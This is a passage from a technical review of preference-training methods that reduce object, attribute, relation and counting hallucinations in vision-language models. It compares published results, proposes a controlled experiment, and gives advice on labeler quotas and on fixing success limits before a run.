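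The comparison with plain LLaVA also overstates the effect of the feedback. Plain LLaVA had a $\text{CHAIR}_I$ of 9.1, but the version without reinforcement learning was already at 4.8, so most of the drop to 3.9 must have another cause, perhaps a different starting checkpoint. The average description length also fell from 216 to 60, which tends to lower CHAIR by itself.

FGAIF never uses the object reward alone. Testing this would only require setting $w_{\text{att}}$ and $w_{\text{rel}}$ to zero, because the reward models already exist and Jing and Du have released their code.

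### Closest attempts since

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested, without any training, whether reducing object errors also reduces other kinds of error. In five models, they looked for internal components that were more active when the model wrongly said that an absent object was present. They then reduced the output of those components, typically to a half or a quarter. On POPE's hardest questions, wrong "yes" answers fell by 40% to 76%, and accuracy dropped by at most two points.

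They applied the same settings to AMBER. Errors on relation questions fell by 36% to 47% in three of the five models, but errors on attribute questions fell clearly in only two, by 17% and 23%. Liu, Zhong and colleagues suggest that relation errors, like invented objects, come mainly from expectations about what usually goes together, whereas attribute errors may come from imprecise vision. This fits Zhang, Zhan and Wang's finding that language habit is only weakly linked to attribute errors. Some of the reduction may just reflect the models answering "no" more often.

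This result differs from FINER's, where object-only training helped attributes as much as relations. The difference may come from the methods, because turning down a component can only remove a bad habit, while training can also teach a model to compare a claim with the image more carefully. Both studies suggest that work on objects alone can help with other errors, but they lead to different predictions about which ones.

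An experiment by Khayatan and colleagues also comes close to isolating one kind of error. They removed different kinds of training pairs while keeping the total at 20,000 examples, and only removing the attribute pairs worsened results on every test. In those pairs, a language model had rewritten a correct answer to give an object a wrong property. Pairs that used the same questions but were made differently were less useful. The benefit may therefore come more from contrasting two nearly identical answers than from the focus on attributes.

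Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models*, have the best experimental design of these studies, though they did not study hallucination or AI feedback. They trained Qwen2.5-VL on one of 13 visual tasks at a time, including counting and spatial reasoning, and tested it on all 13, using three model sizes with four random seeds each. Training on one task sometimes improved performance on another and sometimes reduced it. In the 32-billion-parameter model, nine tasks all helped one another, while the largest such groups in the smaller models had three or four. Transfer measured in a small model may therefore underestimate transfer in a large one.

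They also correct for how much room a score has to improve:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{100 - \text{score before}}$$

By this measure, FINER's object-only training closed 16% of the gap on attributes but only 9% on relations, even though the gains in points were nearly equal.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares object-only feedback with mixed feedback on descriptions that the model writes itself. An experiment that does could look like this:

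1. Start every run from the same model. Have it describe each training image several times, split the descriptions into claims, and sort the claims into objects, attributes, relations and counts. Measure the labeler's accuracy on each kind before using it.
2. Build an object-only set of 20,000 preference pairs, in which the better answer has fewer invented objects and nothing else affects the choice.
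3. Build a mixed set of the same size, with 5,000 pairs chosen for each of the four kinds.
4. Add two controls. An object-only set of 5,000 pairs has the same number of object pairs as the mixed set. A set of 20,000 pairs with randomly chosen winners shows what training on the model's own answers does without useful feedback.
5. In every set, match the better and worse answers for length and number of claims, so that none of them teaches the model to say less.
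6. Train on each set with at least five random seeds and save the model at several stages. Compare the models at the same object rate as well as at the end of training.
7. Have people count right and wrong claims of each kind in new descriptions, without knowing which model wrote them. Report coverage too.

The quotas in step 3 matter because model answers contain far more claims about objects than about anything else. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) checked 19,610 objects, 2,562 attributes and 897 relationships for its 7-billion-parameter model's training data. Objects made up 85% of the checks, so a "mixed" set collected without quotas would differ little from an object-only one.

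The results could be scored with HalFscore, a measure from *PerturboLLaVA* (2025). It gives precision, which penalizes false claims, and recall, which penalizes omissions. It sorts hallucinations into objects, attributes and relations, so counts would need a separate category.

The experiment can detect smaller effects with more seeds. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average scores for two training sets have to differ by about 3.4 points to be distinguishable from chance with three seeds each, and by about 2.2 points with five. Distinguishing a 20% error rate on colors from a 16% rate also takes about 700 stated colors per model, or 350 descriptions with two colors each, and somewhat more if errors cluster in the same descriptions.

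The table uses colors as an example, but results for positions and counts can be read the same way. In every row except the last two, the mixed set has reduced the share of stated colors that are wrong, and the random control has not.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Object-only feedback reduces the share of wrong colors as much as mixed feedback, with as many correct colors as before | Full transfer, so separate feedback on colors is unnecessary for this model |
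| Object-only feedback reduces the share by less | Partial transfer, so feedback on colors is still worth its cost |
| Object-only feedback leaves the share unchanged, but the model states fewer colors | No transfer; there are fewer color errors only because there are fewer colors |
| Object-only feedback raises the share | Training on objects harms color recognition |
| Mixed feedback doesn't reduce the share either | The labeler or the model's vision is too weak on colors, so the experiment says little about transfer |
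| The random control improves as much as the others | The extra training caused the gain, not the feedback |

Even full transfer would leave its cause unclear. As with CHAIR-DPO's pairs, the better answers may also have fewer wrong colors, in which case the "object-only" pairs would teach colors directly. To test this, the researchers could repeat the object-only run with pairs that differ in a single object, such as "near a bench" and "near a tree" when only the tree is real. Such pairs are easy to make. For *ViCrit*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 change one detail at a time in long human-written captions, producing 875,000 altered captions. If colors improve with whole answers but not with single-object pairs, the transfer came from errors that happened to occur together in the training data. It could then disappear with a different base model or labeler, even if the rate of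 invented objects fell just as much.

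## Add the missing kinds of error to the feedback

If training has reduced invented objects but not wrong colors, positions or counts, developers can add those kinds of error to the feedback. They can insert errors into correct answers, or check the model's own answers for more kinds of error. Both methods need a labeler that can tell which detail is right, because the model will learn the labeler's mistakes, such as wrong counts.

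### Put one error into a correct answer

Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, made 30,000 preference pairs by editing answers from LLaVA's training data. The original is the better answer, and a copy with a changed detail is the worse one. For example, "There are four planes visible in the image" becomes "There are six planes visible in the image". The method, VaPR, works as follows:

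1. The team removed examples that don't suit editing, such as multiple-choice questions. They also removed questions about text in images, because earlier work suggested that reading depends mainly on image resolution and fine-grained perception. About 270,000 examples remained.
2. They sorted these into ten categories by keywords in the question, such as "color", "many" for counting and "where" for position, and took a sample from each.
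3. GPT-4o received the question, the correct answer and instructions for that category, but not the image. It changed the relevant words and kept the rest as close to the original as possible.
4. For colors and counts, the instructions also listed recently overused values that GPT-4o had to avoid. Otherwise the model in training might learn that "six" is usually wrong.

The two answers in a pair are therefore almost identical. Turning one into the other takes 6 word changes on average, compared with 62 for RLAIF-V's pairs, so the model has little to learn from except the changed detail.

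GPT-4o doesn't need to count anything, because the number treated as correct comes from the original answer. Three annotators checked 500 pairs and found that 97% of the edited answers were wrong in the intended way. They did not separately check the original answers against the images, so a wrong count in LLaVA's data could still end up in the preferred answer.

Wadhawan and colleagues trained six models with DPO and tested them on CV-Bench, which scores four skills separately. Depth questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera, and distance questions ask which is closer to a third object.

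| Model | Counting | Position | Depth | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 54.3 → 57.2 | 71.2 → 70.8 | 70.0 → 71.7 | 56.3 → 54.3 |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 58.8 → 58.9 | 68.2 → 69.9 | 69.7 → 72.7 | 55.8 → 59.7 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 66.6 → 68.2 | 67.5 → 68.3 | 65.8 → 68.5 | 67.5 → 72.2 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 67.0 → 66.6 | 79.5 → 81.9 | 85.5 → 82.7 | 72.8 → 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 68.5 → 68.9 | 74.8 → 75.1 | 78.2 → 79.3 | 66.3 → 69.2 |
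| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68.5 → 69.2 | 90.0 → 90.6 | 86.7 → 86.8 | 78.5 → 81.2 |
| Average change | +0.9 | +0.9 | +1.0 | +2.6 |

Four of the 24 scores fell. The depth and distance scores are consistent with tests of 600 questions each, and on a test that size, a change of two or three points for one model could be chance. The gain on distance is more convincing because five of the six models improved by at least 2.7 points.

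Counting hardly improved, although it was one of the ten categories. Even a pair with the right number doesn't teach a model how to count. Some of the position pairs may not require a model to judge position. In one published example, a toilet "outdoors, surrounded by a field" becomes a toilet in the corner of a tiled bathroom, so a model can tell the answers apart by recognizing the scene.

These gains are small, but they compare well with the alternatives. In the same tests, RLAIF-V training lowered the smaller LLaVA's overall CV-Bench score from 62.1 to 59.8, while VaPR raised it to 62.9. Training on VaPR's correct answers alone lowered the scores of all six models by between 1 and 12 points, so the benefit came from the contrast between right and wrong answers.

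Training also shifted the models from favoring "yes" to favoring "no" on NaturalBench, where the two answers are right equally often. Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the shift to better perception, but an unbiased model would give each answer about equally often. The shift was largest in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. The share of question groups it answered entirely correctly still rose from 14.9 to 18.2, so training did more than make it say "no" more often.

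Creating the data with GPT-4o cost about $300. Qwen3-32B, an open model, worked nearly as well as GPT-4o when it did the editing, except on long descriptions and reasoning questions, where it sometimes changed one detail but not the others that depended on it.

### Ask true and false questions together

FINER-Tuning trains a model on questions with one changed detail. Xiao, Kim and colleagues paired each false question with a true one, as the table shows for the car with the yellow bumper.

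| Question | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does this image contain a car with a yellow bumper? | Yes, this image contains a car with a yellow bumper. | No, but this image contains a car with a chrome bumper. |
| Does this image contain a car with a chrome bumper? | No, but this image contains a car with a yellow bumper. | Yes, this image contains a car with a chrome bumper. |

"Yes" is right once and "no" is right once, so the model can't do well by preferring either.

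The true details come from image captions, which a language model wrote from transcripts of annotators describing the images aloud. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter language model, generates the false details from the caption without seeing the image, so a "false" detail can be true if the caption leaves it out. The team's benchmarks give a rough idea of how often this happens. Other language models proposed the false details for those benchmarks, and the team replaced about 2% of them after a check by a vision-language model. The check had false alarms and probably missed some cases, but 2% is a tolerable error rate for training data.

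FINER-Tuning doesn't cover counting. The instructions for changing an object tell Phi-4 to keep the number, so "two cats" can become "two bicycles" but not "three cats".

The team trained LLaVA 1.6, from 2024, and three models from 2025. Each cell shows the change in points on FINER-CompreCap, whose questions resemble the training questions, followed by the change on AMBER.

| Model | Objects | Attributes | Relations |
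|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | +23.1 / +1.5 | +25.4 / −1.0 | +16.6 / +20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | +2.2 / −0.1 | +4.5 / +0.5 | +8.2 / +1.5 |
| InternVL-3.5 8B | +2.1 / +0.2 | +6.4 / +0.2 | +14.3 / +0.5 |
| InternVL-3.5 14B | +5.5 / −0.1 | +10.8 / +1.6 | +24.2 / −0.4 |

Paired scores like FINER-CompreCap's can change more than plain accuracy. As on CRPE, the newer models mostly didn't show the same gains on relations when the questions were in a different style. Only LLaVA 1.6, the oldest and weakest of the four, improved a lot on AMBER's relation questions.

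However, the training did little harm. The average score on six general tests rose for all four models, by 0.3 to 1.9 points. The three newer models also had slightly higher coverage in their AMBER descriptions, so they did not reduce errors by mentioning fewer objects.

Xiao, Kim and colleagues also tested which parts of the training method matter, using InternVL-3.5-8B. They compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the right answer without showing it a wrong one. The first three score columns are from FINER-CompreCap.

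| Training | Questions | Objects | Attributes | Relations | RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.2 | 71.9 | 49.8 | 91.5 |
| Supervised | False only | 47.4 | 59.7 | 53.8 | 69.1 |
| Supervised | True and false | 37.5 | 49.5 | 55.2 | 92.2 |
| DPO | False only | 75.8 | 75.2 | 52.4 | 93.1 |
| DPO | True and false | 76.5 | 78.3 | 64.1 | 93.1 |

With DPO, false questions alone raised the relation score by 2.6 points, while false and true questions together raised it by 14.3. The effect on objects was much smaller. Feedback that adds relation errors should therefore also include true statements about relations.

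Supervised fine-tuning on both kinds of question halved the object score. With false questions only, it also lowered accuracy on RePOPE's plain yes/no questions to 69.1, probably because every answer in training began with "no". Adding true questions fixed that problem but not the loss on FINER-CompreCap. The comparison with DPO is not entirely fair, because supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate 20 times higher, and large updates can damage existing skills. VaPR's results also support DPO, though, so it is the safer choice for this kind of data.

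### Have the model correct its own answers

VaPR and FINER-Tuning use planted errors, which may differ from the ones a model makes by itself. AVES-DPO, the method in *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, starts from the model's own mistakes:

1. The model describes a COCO image, and a program lists the objects, attributes and relations in the description.
2. Two object detectors check each object. If they disagree, two Qwen3-VL models look at the image, and their verdict counts only if they agree.
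3. The same two Qwen3-VL models check the attributes and relations of the confirmed objects. Again, both must agree. If a detail is wrong, they pick a replacement from a fixed list.
4. The model rewrites its description to fix the errors, then adds more detail. The new version goes through the same checks, and the team discards it if it still fails after a few attempts.
5. DPO trains the model to prefer the final version to the original. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 had 5,200 such pairs and the 13-billion-parameter version 4,600.

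The lists cover 148 kinds of object, 38 attributes (23 of them colors) and 17 relations, but no numbers or text. The team also left out scenes with several objects of the same kind, the ones that require counting.

As a check, GPT-4o compared the two answers in 500 of the pairs. It rated the corrected answer better in 88% of cases for objects, 87% for attributes and 85% for relations. If these ratings are accurate, the labelers were nearly as reliable on relations as on objects.

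The table gives accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions. It includes SENTINEL, whose feedback is almost entirely about objects, to show what the extra checks add.

| AMBER questions | 7B, before | SENTINEL | AVES-DPO | 13B, before | SENTINEL | AVES-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 87.4 | 91.4 | 90.6 | 83.8 | 85.5 | 82.6 |
| State | 75.3 | 77.4 | 79.1 | 80.0 | 79.9 | 76.0 |
| Number | 80.7 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 84.8 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
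| Action | 84.2 | 87.6 | 87.0 | 85.7 | 85.5 | 87.8 |
| Relation | 58.5 | 48.7 | 66.6 | 63.0 | 65.6 | 77.5 |

Relations improved most with AVES-DPO, which checks them directly. Scores rose by 8 points in the smaller model and 14.5 in the larger one. SENTINEL's object feedback lowered the smaller model's relation score by almost 10 points and raised the larger model's by less than 3. Feedback on objects alone was therefore an unreliable way to improve relations.

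The gain on relations also came from few examples. For the larger model, the labelers checked 1,098 relations and found 41.9% of them wrong, or about 460 relation errors in 4,600 pairs.

Some of the smaller model's improvement comes from answering "no" more often. By the same calculation as for RLAIF-V, its correct "yes" answers fell from about 27% to 24% of all questions, while its correct "no" answers rose from 52% to 59%.

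Feedback that checked attributes did not reliably improve accuracy on them. Accuracy on state questions, which include color, rose by 3.8 points in the smaller model and fell by 4.0 in the larger one. Accuracy on number questions, which the feedback didn't cover, hardly changed. On MMHal-Bench's 12 counting questions, the smaller model's average score fell from 2.33 to 0.83, but that is too few questions to tell whether counting got worse.

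The larger model also scored lower on MME, a set of yes/no tests with a top score of 200 in each category. Its score fell from 170 to 155 on color, from 120 to 100 on position and from 132.5 to 72.5 on reading text. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* attributes the losses to the model becoming too cautious to use its general knowledge, but judging a position or reading a word requires little such knowledge. The smaller model showed no such drop, and its text score rose from 125 to 140. A method that works on one model may therefore harm a larger version of it.

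Both models also mentioned far fewer real objects, even though the rewriting step was supposed to add detail. The smaller model's coverage on AMBER fell from 50.5% to 40.8%. For every 100 real objects in the images, its descriptions mentioned about 2.5 fewer invented objects and 9.7 fewer real ones. HSA-DPO removed more invented objects and lost less than half as many real ones. More data lowered coverage further, to 37.8% at 10,900 pairs.

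### Set a quota for each kind of error

Rare kinds of error stay rare in the training data unless developers set quotas. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment*, searched about 17 million images for pairs that look alike but differ in some detail, such as whether a butterfly faces left or right. GPT-4o named the main difference in each pair and wrote an answer for each image that is right for that image but wrong for the other. People lightly checked its work.

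The team planned for nine kinds of difference, but 1,745 of the 5,025 image pairs concern color and appearance, while only 318 concern count, 282 position and 131 text. Kim and Yoon report only overall hallucination scores, so the results don't show whether a few hundred pairs are enough for the rarer kinds.

A sensible order of work is:

1. Decide how much useful feedback each kind of error needs, including objects, so that the earlier gain doesn't disappear.
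2. Measure the labeler's accuracy on each kind separately, then set the quotas.
3. Write down which test results would be acceptable.
4. Train the model with DPO, using true and false statements of every kind.
5. Rerun every by-type test, including those for kinds of error that the training did not cover.

The audit formula can turn the labeler's accuracy into a quota. If every pair in a quota differs in the intended kind of error, a labeler with accuracy $a$ gives $2a-1$ net correct pairs for each pair it labels. The number of pairs to collect is therefore

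$$\text{quota} = \frac{\text{net correct pairs wanted}}{2a-1}$$

Suppose the developers want 2,000 net correct pairs of each kind. The accuracies in this example are invented.

| Kind of error | Labeler's accuracy | Quota |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.95 | 2,222 |
| Attribute | 0.90 | 2,500 |
| Relation | 0.80 | 3,333 |
| Counting | 0.70 | 5,000 |
| Text | 0.60 | 10,000 |

The total is about 23,000 pairs, more than two-fifths of them for text. If the developers get better labels by using images whose exact text they already know, and reach an accuracy of 0.95, the text quota drops to 2,222 pairs and the total to about 15,300.

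More pairs can make up for a labeler's random mistakes but not for its consistent ones. A labeler that always undercounts crowds will teach the model to undercount them too. The developers should therefore check the labeler's accuracy separately on small and large numbers, and drop the ranges where it is often wrong. They could instead take counts from images in which people have marked every object of one kind.

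### Decide in advance what counts as success

The limits should be set before the training run, because a bad result is easy to explain away after seeing it. They should also allow for chance. The numbers in the following example are all invented.

| Check | Before | After | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with an invented object | 20% | 13% | At most 15% | Met |
| Stated colors that are wrong | 18% | 12% | At most 14% | Met |
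| Position questions answered correctly | 62% | 68% | At least 67% | Met |
| "How many" questions answered correctly | 52% | 53% | At least 57% | Missed |
| Altered words copied exactly | 68% | 74% | At least 73% | Met |
| Questions with true premises accepted | 97% | 91% | At least 95% | Missed |
| Coverage | 60% | 59% | At least 58% | Met |
| Science questions (not in the training) | 70% | 69% | At least 68% | Met |

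The last row guards against losses outside the training data. For example, Kim and Yoon's method lowered LLaVA's score on ScienceQA from 68.5 to 63.7. Many ScienceQA questions depend more on knowledge than on the image.

The two missed limits call for different responses. The counting feedback didn't help, but the model still counts about as well as before, so the developers could use it while they look for better count labels. The drop in accepted premises is a new fault. The model now objects to 9% of reasonable questions, up from 3%, so the developers should add more questions with true premises and train it again before releasing it.

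The second run needs fresh test questions. If the developers keep retraining until a model passes the same test, they may choose one that passed by chance.
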